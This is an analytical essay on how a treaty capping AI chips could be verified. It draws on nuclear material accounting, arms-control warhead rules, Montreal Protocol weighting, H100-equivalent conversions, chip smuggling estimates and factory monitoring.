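Better records would be cheaper than more inspections. If inspectors gave operators a short time to explain each mismatch, and the operators could clear up 90% of the innocent ones, the honest country would average about 0.5 unexplained mismatches in a sample of 4,600. The violator would average 2.8. An alarm triggered by two or more unexplained mismatches would catch the violator 76% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 8%. But inspectors have to be able to check each explanation on the spot, for example by finding the chip in the neighbouring rack. If operators had a week to locate a missing chip, a violator could use that time to bring it back.

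Inspectors can also learn from where the mismatches occur. If a violator took all 10,000 chips from one of the 500 data centres, inspectors who checked 15 chips at each site would probably find three or four mismatches there. At an honest site, two would be very unusual. If inspectors raised an alarm whenever a single site had two or more mismatches, they would catch the violator about 92% of the time and raise a false alarm somewhere in the country about 5% of the time, with only 7,500 checks in all. This assumes that innocent errors are scattered at random. They may not be, since one bad file could list 5,000 chips in the wrong building, but inspectors could settle that case by checking the other building.

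A violator who understood this would spread the diversion over many sites, where it would look like ordinary error. That would require accomplices at every site, so whistleblowers and interviews would be more likely to help detect it.

The parties could also decide in two stages. Five mismatches in a sample of 4,600 would lead to a second, larger sample, but not to an accusation. An honest country would face a second sample about every other year, and a country with 10,000 missing chips about four years in five. Only a second result above its own threshold, such as 56 mismatches in 44,000 checks, would go to the joint commission as a compliance question. The treaty would have to set both thresholds before the first inspection, because after a bad result each side would have a reason to argue for a different number.

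## Interchangeable chips and accounting by quantity

A cap on chips limits how many a country has, regardless of which individual chips. Nuclear inspectors already account for uranium and plutonium by quantity. They add what came in to the opening stock, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they find. This method would work fairly well for chips, and better if inspectors also recorded serial numbers whenever they counted. Setting one cap for different models is harder, because any exchange rate between them will be wrong for some uses. By the usual formula, Nvidia's H20 counts as 15% of an H100, although its memory is faster than the H100's.

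### What can replace an H100

Goods are *fungible* if one unit serves as well as another, so that only the quantity matters. Two H100s come close to this, but the name does not fully specify the chip. Nvidia sold the H100 both as a module for dense servers and as a plug-in card, and the card performs only about three-quarters as many operations per second. A chip's usefulness also depends on how it is connected to other chips. An H100 in a cluster of 20,000 can contribute to a training run that the same chip could not handle in a university workstation.

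Different chip models can replace each other only at an exchange rate. In Epoch AI's example, Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI calls the H100e an imperfect proxy because it relies on specifications on paper. One problem is that chips differ in memory. An AI model with 70 billion parameters, stored in eight bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes, so it just fits on an H100, which has 80 gigabytes, but needs at least three of Google's older TPU v4 chips, which have 32 each. A company that wrote its software for Nvidia's chips may also have to rewrite parts of it for TPUs, and until it does, a TPU is worth less to the company than the exchange rate implies.

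Counting in H100e can also overstate the capability of chips designed around export controls. Nvidia's H800, made for China, counts as a full H100e because it matches the H100 in 8-bit operations, but its links to neighbouring chips run at less than half the speed. The count is fair for a job that fits on one chip, but in a large training run the H800 would spend more of its time waiting for data than an H100 would.

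A company that rents computing over the internet doesn't need any particular chip. It pays for chip-hours, and the cloud provider chooses the machines. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the provider and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic don't own the vast majority of the computing they use. Chip-hours are not fully interchangeable. One chip running for 10,000 hours performs as many operations as 10,000 chips running for one hour, but it takes more than a year. A large training run also needs its chips close together and connected by fast links.

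A national count would miss computing rented abroad however accurate it was, because the chips stay on the other country's account.

### Warheads that move between missiles

Arms negotiators had a similar problem with nuclear warheads. A warhead is small, and a crew can move it to another missile or into storage without satellites seeing it. START I addressed this by assigning each missile type a set number of warheads. According to the Congressional Research Service, this was usually the largest number that the type had carried in tests.

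A government could lower the official warhead count for one of its missile types by removing some warheads, but it might put them back later. The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (START I) guarded against this with rules on the missiles that carried the warheads. If a party removed more than two warheads per missile, it had to destroy the platform that held them and install a new one. It also couldn't keep missiles of the same type with different official warhead counts at the same base.

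The 2002 Moscow Treaty, which came between START I and New START, let each side decide what counted as a deployed warhead. The United States included bombs and cruise missiles stored at bomber bases. According to Kristensen (2010), a nuclear weapons researcher at the Federation of American Scientists, the United States then moved large numbers of them to central storage, where they no longer counted.

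New START did not limit stored warheads, and it counted each bomber as one warhead, so a base with 22 B-52s counted as 22 even if its bunkers held hundreds of weapons. Kristensen calculated that this rule would have left about 450 American and 860 Russian warheads uncounted in 2010. American officials told him that they had wanted to count the actual numbers, but that Russia would not let inspectors into the bunkers.

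It is safer for a chip treaty to account for the whole stock of chips than to limit only server slots. Both governments could accept uncounted warheads in storage because a warhead is no threat until someone mounts it on a missile or bomber, and the nuclear treaty limited both. A spare chip is likewise useless until someone puts it in a server with power and cooling. But under a limit on slots alone, an operator who replaced H100s with B200s would get 2.5 times the capacity from the same number of slots, and the chips awaiting installation would be available for break-out.

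### How nuclear inspectors balance the books

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, concentrates on uranium and plutonium because getting hold of weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, as Baker explains. Its 2022 safeguards glossary sets out the method. The operator divides a plant into *material balance areas*, zones where it can measure everything that enters and leaves. It then measures the stock in each area at the beginning and end of a period, usually about a year. If $P_B$ is the opening stock, $X$ the receipts and other increases, $Y$ the removals and $P_E$ the closing stock, the material unaccounted for is

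$$\text{MUF} = (P_B + X - Y) - P_E$$

The part in brackets is the amount the operator should have according to the books. A positive result means that some material is missing, and a negative one means that the operator has more than that amount.

How much material unaccounted for (MUF) is worrying depends on the material's form. A power reactor is an *item facility*, where the fuel comes in sealed assemblies that inspectors can identify and count. The MUF there should be zero, and any other result needs investigating, even if the cause turns out to be a clerical mistake. An enrichment or reprocessing plant is a *bulk handling facility*, which works with gas, liquid or powder. Some MUF is normal there because every measurement has some error and a little material sticks to the pipes. Inspectors compare the MUF with $\sigma_{\text{MUF}}$, the standard deviation of the combined measurement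 errors, to see whether those errors could explain it.

The IAEA expects the error to be about 0.2% at an enrichment plant and 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant. For a reprocessing plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, $\sigma_{\text{MUF}}$ is about 80 kilograms, or ten times the significant quantity of 8 kilograms. Inspectors can detect a loss 95% of the time, with false alarms only 5% of the time, if the loss is at least about $3.3\,\sigma$, which is 264 kilograms at this plant.

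Inspectors therefore use more than a single annual balance. At large plants, operators can keep detailed records that let the IAEA close the balance more often, over smaller amounts of material. Inspectors also add up the MUF over several periods, because someone who steals a little at a time will leave a series of small shortfalls. Cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved material between measurements.

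The IAEA distinguishes items from bulk material by whether they are identified individually, so being countable isn't enough to make chips items. It treats fuel pellets as bulk material if nobody identifies them individually. Once a factory has sealed the pellets into a fuel assembly with its own identity, the assembly is an item.

Chips go through a similar change during manufacture. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 silicon wafers with 60 chips on each and reports that 70% of the chips, or 420,000, work. If the true share is 71%, there are 6,000 more working chips, which a dishonest manufacturer could write off as defective. Manufacturers treat these percentages as trade secrets, so outsiders would have trouble spotting the difference. Inspectors would do better to count the rejects, test a few and watch the factory crush them. Leftovers are also a weak point in nuclear accounting, where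 the IAEA expects an error of 4% for stores of scrap and 25% for stores of waste.

In nuclear accounting, a government can also ask for a separate balance area around a commercially sensitive step, so that inspectors measure what goes in and out without studying the process. A data centre could do the same for a tenant's hall. Inspectors would count chips at the door and check the stock inside at agreed times, without needing to know what the tenant was computing.

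### A balance for one country

The figures in this table are invented. They cover one country's H100s for one year, and the last column gives the standard deviation of the error in each entry.

| | H100s | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Plus imports | 600,000 | 3,000 |
| Minus exports and destroyed chips | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Stock according to the books | 1,500,000 | |
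| Closing count | 1,488,000 | 2,500 |
| Unaccounted for | 12,000 | 4,500 |

If the four errors are independent, the error in the balance is the square root of the sum of their squares:

$$\sqrt{2{,}000^2 + 3{,}000^2 + 1{,}000^2 + 2{,}500^2} = 4{,}500$$

The shortfall is about 2.7 times that. Ordinary errors would produce a shortfall of 12,000 or more only about four times in a thousand, so something has probably gone wrong. A shortfall of 5,000 would have been unremarkable. By the $3.3\,\sigma$ rule, this account can reliably detect a loss of about 15,000 chips. That is good enough if the parties are worried about hidden stocks of 100,000, but far too coarse if a few hundred chips matter.

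The 12,000 missing chips might be in a secret data centre, but the shortfall doesn't prove that the government cheated. An exporter might have failed to report a shipment, a recycler might have crushed old chips without reporting it, or customs might have recorded one delivery twice. Inspectors can't tell from the balance whether chips are hidden at home, where they still count toward the country's limit, or have gone abroad, where they count toward another country's.

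A perfect balance doesn't prove honesty either. If the government hides 12,000 chips and reports that it destroyed them, the accounts still balance. Inspectors therefore have to check removals as carefully as the stock. The balance also doesn't reveal undeclared smuggled chips, because they appear in neither the imports nor the closing count. They appear as a shortfall in the accounts of the country they left, if that country keeps accounts.

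The IAEA compares shipments with receipts and sends governments a statement of the results twice a year. This would be too slow for chips, because at the 2025 rate of sales, companies would sell about 6.5 million H100e between statements.

A surplus of chips could be more worrying than a shortfall. At a plutonium plant, measurement error alone often produces a small apparent gain. But if inspectors found 1,512,000 H100s in a country whose records listed 1,500,000, they would have found 12,000 undeclared chips and would have good reason to ask how many more there were.

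### When serial numbers are worth the cost

This calculation doesn't require serial numbers. If the whole country is one balance area, a chip can move between two of its data centres without changing any total, so the owner doesn't have to report the move. Only factories, importers, exporters and recyclers need to make entries during the year. That would eliminate most of the ten million or more notices that a full registry might receive.

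But a plain count would let a country present the same chips at two sites, a trick that New START's identifiers guarded against for missiles. The IAEA prevents this with nuclear material partly by using seals and cameras. Inspectors could also count every site on the same day, but 500 sites would require a great many inspectors. It would be easier to record serial numbers and check them for duplicates by computer.

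Serial numbers also make a shortfall much easier to investigate. Without them, investigators know only that 12,000 of 1.5 million chips are missing. With two successive lists of serial numbers, they can cross out the chips that the country exported or destroyed, then identify the 12,000 missing chips and the building where each was a year ago. If 11,000 came from the same building, they can start there. The owner of numbered chips also has less of an excuse than the operator of a plutonium plant, who can often blame a shortfall on measurement error without anyone being able to show otherwise.

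A sensible compromise would be to record every serial number at the factory, at the border, at each stocktake and at destruction, without requiring a notice for every domestic move. A list of 20 million serial numbers fits on a memory stick. Inspectors would still have to check a sample of the chips, and they would first need a current list from each operator, since the central record could be a year old.

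The compromise should be adequate if the significant quantity is 100,000 H100e, and perhaps if it is 10,000. It won't be adequate if the parties worry about a few hundred H100e, which could finish a prohibited training run long before the next stocktake. The parties would then need something closer to New START's running notifications, however burdensome they are.

Some chips are too weak to be worth numbering individually. If a treaty rates an old model at a twentieth of an H100, 1,000 missing chips amount to only 50 H100-equivalents, so counting that model by the pallet is probably enough.

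### Obligations on tonnes of uranium

Governments also use accounting by quantity to enforce conditions on nuclear exports. Australia sells uranium only for peaceful use. *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, published by Australia's foreign ministry, gives the example of a Japanese utility that buys Australian uranium and has it converted to a gas in Canada, enriched in France, made into fuel in Japan and reprocessed in Britain. Along the way it mixes with uranium from other countries, so nobody can tell which atoms are Australian.

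Australia therefore attaches its conditions to a quantity of uranium. Under the *principle of equivalence*, when Australian uranium is mixed with other uranium and can no longer be distinguished, an equal quantity of the mixture becomes "Australian-obligated". Under the *principle of proportionality*, the same share of whatever the mixture produces is also obligated. If a plant processes 25 tonnes of Australian uranium mixed with 75 tonnes from elsewhere, a quarter of the product is Australian-obligated. Owners can also exchange obligations between two equivalent batches without moving either one.

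This bookkeeping works on a large scale. *Bilateral Safeguards*, a report by Australia's safeguards office (ASNO), lists 140,687 tonnes of Australian-obligated depleted uranium held abroad at the end of 2020. ASNO concluded that all Australian-obligated material was satisfactorily accounted for, though it relied heavily on reports from its treaty partners. For 2021, it recorded transfers at every stage from conversion to the reactor, including 4,026 tonnes to Canada for conversion and 8 tonnes to a reactor in Switzerland. In the United States, an NRC regulation, *Restrictions on the use of Australian-obligated source material*, bars military uses such as naval propulsion and depleted uranium munitions.

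The Parliament of Australia's *Obligation Exchanges* quotes an objection from the environmental group Friends of the Earth Sydney that Australian atoms "can and do get used" in the French and British weapons cycles. Under the principle of equivalence, that would not be a breach as long as the same quantity of equivalent material stayed under safeguards. It makes no physical difference which atoms end up in a bomb. The stronger objection is that using Australian uranium in a power station may free other uranium for weapons. Conditions on a quantity of uranium constrain the buyer only if it is short of uranium that comes without conditions.

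Suppose an exporter sells 10,000 H100s on condition that nobody uses them for military work, and accounting by quantity lets the buyer meet the condition with any 10,000 H100s it owns. This is much easier to check than tracking the original chips. But if the buyer has 50,000 in all, it can use the other 40,000 for military work, and the condition may change nothing. A national cap doesn't have this weakness because it covers every chip, so accounting by quantity suits caps better than restrictions on use.

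The Australian system also has a rule about quality that a chip treaty should copy. The Parliament of Australia's *Equivalence and Proportionality* explains that an owner can't substitute a different category of material, such as natural or depleted uranium for enriched uranium. Under a similar rule for chips, the owner of 10,000 obligated H100s couldn't substitute 67,000 H20s, even though both come to about 10,000 H100e.

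### Adding up unlike chemicals

A national cap requires converting different chip models to a common unit, because one total has to cover every model. The best-known treaty that adds unlike things together is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. *Calculation of control levels*, from the UN Environment Programme, gives the method. A country multiplies its tonnage of each chemical by the chemical's *ozone-depleting potential*, the damage it does per tonne relative to a refrigerant called CFC-11. It then adds up the results within each group of chemicals. For example, 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12, with a potential of 1.0, and 500 tonnes of CFC-113, at 0.8, come to 1,400 weighted tonnes.

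A country could make less CFC-12 and more CFC-113 if it stayed within its total for the group containing both. It couldn't trade between groups. Halons, used in fire extinguishers, are in a separate group from these CFCs, so making less halon didn't allow a country to make more refrigerant.

The treaty limited flows, not stocks. UNEP defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and production excludes amounts that the country destroyed, so consumption can be negative. According to Öko-Recherche's *Production and consumption of ozone depleting substances*, consumption in 33 European countries fell from about 420,000 weighted tonnes in 1986 to below zero in 2002 and has been negative in most years since. In 2015 it was minus 3,809 tonnes because European companies had destroyed and exported more than they made and imported. The figure doesn't measure how much refrigerant was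 still inside old refrigerators.

If a chip treaty used the same formula, it would measure how fast a country was adding chips but not how many it had. The parties would first need to declare how many chips they already had, and could then add each year's net flow. They would also have to drop the Montreal Protocol's exemption for chemicals contained in manufactured products, because many AI chips cross borders inside servers and would otherwise go uncounted.

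The weights are a bigger problem. A tonne of CFC-12 does the same damage to the ozone layer whoever releases it, but a chip may be excellent for one kind of work and poor for another, so no single weight is right for every owner.

The IAEA has a weighted unit too, the *effective kilogram*, but uses it sparingly. A kilogram of plutonium counts in full, while uranium enriched to 1% or more counts as its weight times the square of its enrichment. A tonne of uranium at 5% enrichment is 2.5 effective kilograms, and a tonne at 90% is 810. The IAEA uses this unit to decide, for instance, whether a site holds enough material to count as a facility. Its accounts list plutonium and uranium separately, by weight.

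Inspectors under a chip treaty should likewise balance each chip model separately and convert to H100e only to compare the total with the ceiling. If they balanced a country's accounts in H100e, 4,000 missing B200s and 67,000 undeclared H20s would nearly cancel out. Separate accounts would also let the parties change the conversion weights later without recounting the chips.

### Two chips, three exchange rates

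The H20 and the TPU v4 show how much the choice of measure matters. The table uses Nvidia's and Google's published specifications. "TPP" stands for total processing performance, the measure in US export rules. It is the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, using whichever length gives the highest result.

| Measure | H100 | H20 | TPU v4 | 100,000 H20s equal | 100,000 TPU v4s equal |
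|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations (trillions per second) | 1,979 | 296 | 275 | 15,000 H100s | 14,000 H100s |
| 16-bit operations (trillions per second) | 989 | 148 | 275 | 15,000 H100s | 28,000 H100s |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 | 4,400 | 15,000 H100s | 28,000 H100s |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 119,000 H100s | 36,000 H100s |

The H20 and the TPU v4 count as about the same number of H100e, which Epoch AI defines by 8-bit speed. The TPU v4 would count for nearly twice as much as the H20 if the unit were based on 16-bit speed, and the H20 would count for more than three times as much as the TPU v4 if it were based on memory bandwidth.

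Most chips run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so Epoch AI finds that the choice of precision usually doesn't matter. The TPU v4 is an exception because it runs at the same speed with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. A formula based on 8-bit speed ignores the chip's ability to process longer numbers just as fast, while TPP counts it by using the chip's best result at any precision.

The choice of formula also matters for new chips. Nvidia's B300 matches the B200 at 8-bit operations but is about 50% faster at 4-bit ones. The two chips count the same in H100e, but the B300 counts for 50% more in TPP. If developers move much of their work to 4-bit numbers, a cap based on 8-bit operations will miss part of the growth in capacity. TPP also makes an arbitrary assumption, that one 8-bit operation is worth exactly two 4-bit ones, but it is probably the better choice for a treaty.

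Neither formula includes memory. When a language model writes text, the chip repeatedly fetches the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the calculations. An H20 can match or beat an H100 at this work. It is far slower at training, which depends more on arithmetic. The H20's fair weight could be anywhere from about 0.15 to 1.2, depending on how its owner uses it.

### Choosing chips that the formula undervalues

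Suppose a treaty allows a country one million H100e. The country could own a million H100s, with a total memory bandwidth of 3.35 million terabytes per second, or 6.7 million H20s, with about 27 million terabytes per second. The H20s would be expensive, because the country would have to buy, house and power nearly seven times as many chips. But a government that cared more about running AI systems than about training them might pay for them, since it would get eight times the bandwidth under the same cap.

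Manufacturers would also start designing chips around the formula, as they already have under export controls. American rules limited how fast exported chips could do arithmetic, so Nvidia made the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic than the H100 but has slightly faster memory. In April 2025 the US government responded by requiring a licence to export the H20, or any other chip with the same memory or interconnect bandwidth. The US could change its rules alone, but the parties to a treaty would have to agree on a new formula, and whichever side owned more H20s would have a strong reason to refuse.

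START I's negotiators anticipated a similar trick. A government could test a large new missile with only a few warheads, get a low official number for it, and load more later. The treaty therefore set a minimum warhead count for most new missiles. To calculate it, the parties took 40% of the weight that the missile could throw, divided it by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on a new type of missile, and rounded down. If a missile could throw 4,000 kilograms and the lightest warhead weighed 150 kilograms, the missile counted as at least ten warheads, even if it had flown with only four.

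A chip treaty could set a minimum based on memory bandwidth. If every chip had to count for at least 40% of its bandwidth relative to an H100, the H20 would count as 0.48 instead of 0.15, and the country with a cap of one million could own about 2.1 million of them instead of 6.7 million. The 40% figure is borrowed from START I only as an illustration. Any such minimum would overstate what an H20 can do in training, but the parties may prefer that to letting a country own so many more of them.

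A treaty could also set two ceilings. START I limited missiles and bombers, the warheads attributed to them, and the total weight the missiles could throw. Within these limits, it set lower ones for the weapons that most worried Washington. New START dropped the lower limits and let each side choose its own mix. Kristensen pointed out that both governments could then use the room left by the lenient bomber rule to put more warheads on fast ballistic missiles.

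For chips, the second ceiling could be four million terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. A country with a million H100s would be under both limits, and so would one with 400,000 B200s, which have a combined bandwidth of about 3.2 million terabytes per second. A country that chose H20s would reach the bandwidth ceiling at one million chips. Inspectors would need to know how much memory each model had, but the hardware inventory reports that Krawec describes would list memory and networking equipment as well as chips.

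The formula would still leave out networking, so an H800 would count as a full H100 despite its slower links. China would almost certainly object to that. But the error overstates what the owner can do, so nobody could use it to get around the cap.

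## Chips in private ownership and trade

The parties need a list of chips to apply any conversion formula to. American and Russian officials could draw up their lists from military records because their governments owned the missiles. Companies own most AI chips, and no government has a full record of them. Outside researchers can name the owners of about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, but they have traced only 15% of it to specific buildings. New chips are easier to list because most of them pass through a few factories.

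### What the missile treaties could assume

Article XIII of New START, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, barred each side from transferring treaty-limited arms to anyone else. START I had a similar rule in its First Agreed Statement, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. Both treaties made an exception for existing cooperation, so the United States could keep supplying Trident missiles to Britain.

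Article IV of New START listed where each kind of item could be. Deployed ICBM launchers had to stay at ICBM bases and deployed bombers at air bases, while spare missiles could be only at places such as storage sites, repair facilities and test ranges. Article III set when each new item came under the treaty: an ICBM when it first left the factory, a silo when its door was first closed, and a submarine's launch tubes when the submarine was launched. Satellites had a good chance of detecting most of these events.

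A chip treaty couldn't ban transfers, because most countries make no AI chips and have to import them. It would need a rule for which country's total includes the chips a company buys for use abroad. Epoch AI points out that American cloud companies often build data centres in other countries, and that developers or outside investors may own part of the hardware. Suppose an American company has 50,000 H100s in Malaysia. If the treaty counts chips by location, they are part of Malaysia's total, or of no country's if Malaysia hasn't joined. Counting by owner would add them to the American total, but the US government has no authority to order inspections in Malaysia. This problem didn't arise under New START because the treaty required each side to keep its arms on its own territory.

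Counting by location is probably better, because the government that controls the territory can enforce an inspection. The treaty would then need a second rule that counts chips in non-member countries toward the total of the member whose companies own them. Otherwise a company could get around its country's cap by building data centres in a country that hadn't joined. Even with the second rule, it could avoid the cap by selling the data centre to a local partner and renting the chips back.

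### Known owners, unknown addresses

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google has the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies own just over 5%. Inspectors could therefore get most of the opening inventory from a few large companies, which presumably know what they own.

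The remaining chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten list 4.5 million H100e without a named owner, of which 1.12 million belong to Chinese buyers. Smaller known companies and unknown owners hold the other almost 3.4 million, enough for 33 hidden stocks of 100,000 H100e each.

Inspectors can know who owns chips without knowing where they are. Epoch AI has located facilities that house 15% of the total, or about 3 million H100e. Even if named companies own all of those, outside researchers haven't identified the addresses of more than 12 million of the companies' 15.7 million H100e. A serious search could find more than 15%, because Epoch AI looked only for large facilities that it could confirm from public sources. A company that had to declare its chips would also provide the addresses itself.

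Sellers' records are the obvious check on such a declaration, but they don't always match owners' records. Epoch AI generally counts a chip when the chipmaker books the revenue, and the immediate customer may be a company that assembles servers and resells them. Its figures exclude chips that Nvidia has made but not yet sold. An inventory for a single day would have to cover factories, assemblers' warehouses and shipments as well as data centres. Two honest companies could both list the same chip, or both omit it because each expected the other to list it.

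*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, would have national authorities collect several years of sales records from chipmakers, distributors and server companies. Foreign inspectors would check samples of these records. Scher and colleagues argue that even a secret government project probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. That is plausible, but sales records are less useful for chips that have been resold several times, sometimes illegally.

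### The missing 660,000

Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate of chip smuggling to China shows how large the resulting error could be. Epoch AI estimated the total from both the supply side and the demand side.

| Method | Median, H100e through 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chips diverted from legal supply | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chips resold in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
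| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

For the first estimate, the researchers collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. These concern about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equal to 282,000 H100e. Almost 90% of that comes from two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, so the researchers reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims. They then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. Their central guess, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that a quarter of all diversion has been detected, but they consider anything from 10% to 80% possible. Uncertainty about this share accounts for much of the width of the final range.

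The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. It assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for chips that buyers import without a reseller.

The two medians are fairly close, but they aren't fully independent because both methods use several of the same cases. Earlier estimates don't offer much independent support either. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended a figure from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, to get 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI drew on the same think tank for its assumptions about sellers. The combined range is narrower than either original range partly because averaging two sets of simulated results removes some of the extremes. The lower end looks the most solid, since the chips in known allegations add up to almost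 that amount, although some of them may never have arrived in China.

Epoch AI's figure for Chinese ownership, 1.12 million H100e, leaves out smuggled chips. If China declared only that amount and also had 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips, its real stock would be 59% larger than its declaration. At the low and high ends of the range for smuggled chips, it would be 26% and 143% larger.

An incomplete declaration by China might still be honest. Chips exported in breach of US rules can be sold legally within China, and journalists found dozens of sellers, one of whom described typical orders of 200 or 300 chips. Chinese officials may not know who has them all. Owners might also keep quiet because they don't want to expose a supplier or lose future deliveries. An opening inventory would probably need an amnesty that let owners register chips without explaining how they got them. The US government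 would dislike rewarding people who broke its export rules, but without an amnesty the inventory would start with a total that both sides know is wrong.

The Megaspeed case amounts to a small material balance. Bloomberg's reporters found that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Import records and a stocktake were enough to find this gap, without any new technology. The gap doesn't show where the chips are, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none went to China.

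### Searching for undeclared data centres

If the paperwork fails, verification depends on finding the facilities that house the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a facility with 10,000 H100e is still mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide it, and that smaller ones are much harder to find, but they caution that this rests on a single analysis. Scher and colleagues give similar thresholds, describing detection as unclear at 1,000 chips and potentially quite difficult below 100, but this is a judgement rather than a second test.

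The cooling towers that reveal a facility of 10,000 H100e are rare on small buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Inspectors can search for them by satellite without anyone's permission. Aircraft would provide more detail but need access to the other country's airspace, and obtaining electricity records requires the cooperation of its utilities. A government hiding a data centre would presumably refuse both.

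Electricity records would also produce false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. The mines' power demand is as steady as a data centre's. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter, in case someone has turned one into a data centre.

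How much this matters depends again on the significant quantity. Suppose a country hides 100,000 H100e in ten buildings with 10,000 each. If analysts have only a 30% chance of spotting each building, and the chances are independent, they have a 97% chance of finding at least one:

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$$

If the treaty is meant to detect 10,000 hidden H100e, there may be only one building to find, and the chance of finding it is 30%. A violator could also spread 100,000 H100e over a thousand containers, 100 in each. Satellites would be nearly useless against that, but the violator would have to supply and guard a thousand sites, and many more people would know about them. The scattered chips would be less useful for a large training run, though they would still put the country over a numerical cap.

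Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme requires this search only when the agreement begins, provided that every new chip after that goes to a monitored site. Otherwise new chips could keep adding to the hidden stock, and the search would have to continue.

### From Votkinsk to the chip factories

The United States monitored missile factories for a similar reason. Arms Control Wonk's *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility* (2009) explains that mobile missiles are hard to find once they exist, so American inspectors counted them as they left the plant.

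The INF Treaty allowed inspections at Votkinsk because workers there were assembling the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked like the banned SS-20 from the outside, according to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet inspectors meanwhile watched a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. According to the same history, they worked around the clock from July 1988, observed or inspected every vehicle that left, and patrolled the fence on foot at random times.

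INF monitoring ended at both plants in May 2001, according to the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA). Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START I until December 2009. By then the arrangement was lopsided, because Russia was still building long-range missiles and the United States wasn't (The Washington Times, 2009). RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009) quotes a source saying Russia wanted no factory monitoring in the next treaty. Apart from the cost, Russia had an obvious reason to object, since it was the only side with a monitored factory.

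Factory monitoring may suit chips better than most of the other conventions do. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI accelerators use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration makes it feasible to follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, or to halt production if the tracking fails. Scher and colleagues estimate that two or three plants run the process used to make most AI chips. START I provided for continuous monitoring at a similar number of plants, three, though they made far fewer items.

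Inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore anything too small to hold a missile, but a worker could carry an H100 out of a plant in a rucksack. Chip inspectors would therefore have to count chips inside the plant or compare what goes in with what comes out. Suppose each accelerator needs five stacks of memory. If memory makers report sending 5 million stacks to a packaging plant, and the plant reports 900,000 finished accelerators, 500,000 stacks are left over, enough for another 100,000 accelerators. Some of those stacks will be in the storeroom or in rejected chips, and inspectors can ask to see them. To hide finished accelerators, a manufacturer would need its suppliers to falsify their records too.

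Even a perfect factory count would not track much of the chip trade. A missile went from the Votkinsk plant to the Russian armed forces, but an accelerator goes to a server assembler, perhaps to a distributor, and then to a buyer who may resell it. The two largest cases on Epoch AI's smuggling list arose at a server maker and a cloud company. Monitors at TSMC would have counted all of those chips without preventing any of the losses. Their count would still be valuable because it would tell the parties how many new chips they had to account for.

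Monitors in Taiwan would also miss chips made in mainland China. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by the chips' rated speed. Beijing would therefore have to admit foreign monitors to Chinese factories, and it might resist as Moscow did in 2009. China would also be very unlikely to sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent in nuclear inspections. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

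Secret factories are a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think building one for frontier AI chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years. If much weaker chips became dangerous, a secret factory would be easier to build, though it would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

### Bringing the chips to the inspectors

Missiles were easier to inspect partly because they had to be kept at declared bases. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would impose much the same rule on chips by gathering them into monitored facilities. It is the only one of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare that would do this.

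Under the requirement, any group of chips with more than 16 H100e of computing capacity, or more memory than 16 H100s, would have to be in a facility that its government had declared and inspectors could enter. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100e could usually keep operating where it was, once technicians had added cameras and seals. Clusters below 1,000 H100e would have to move, and their owners would use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

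Scher and colleagues would start with the largest clusters:

| Deadline | Clusters under monitoring |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100e |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 H100e |
| Day 100 | Above 100 H100e |
| Year 2 | Above 16 H100e |

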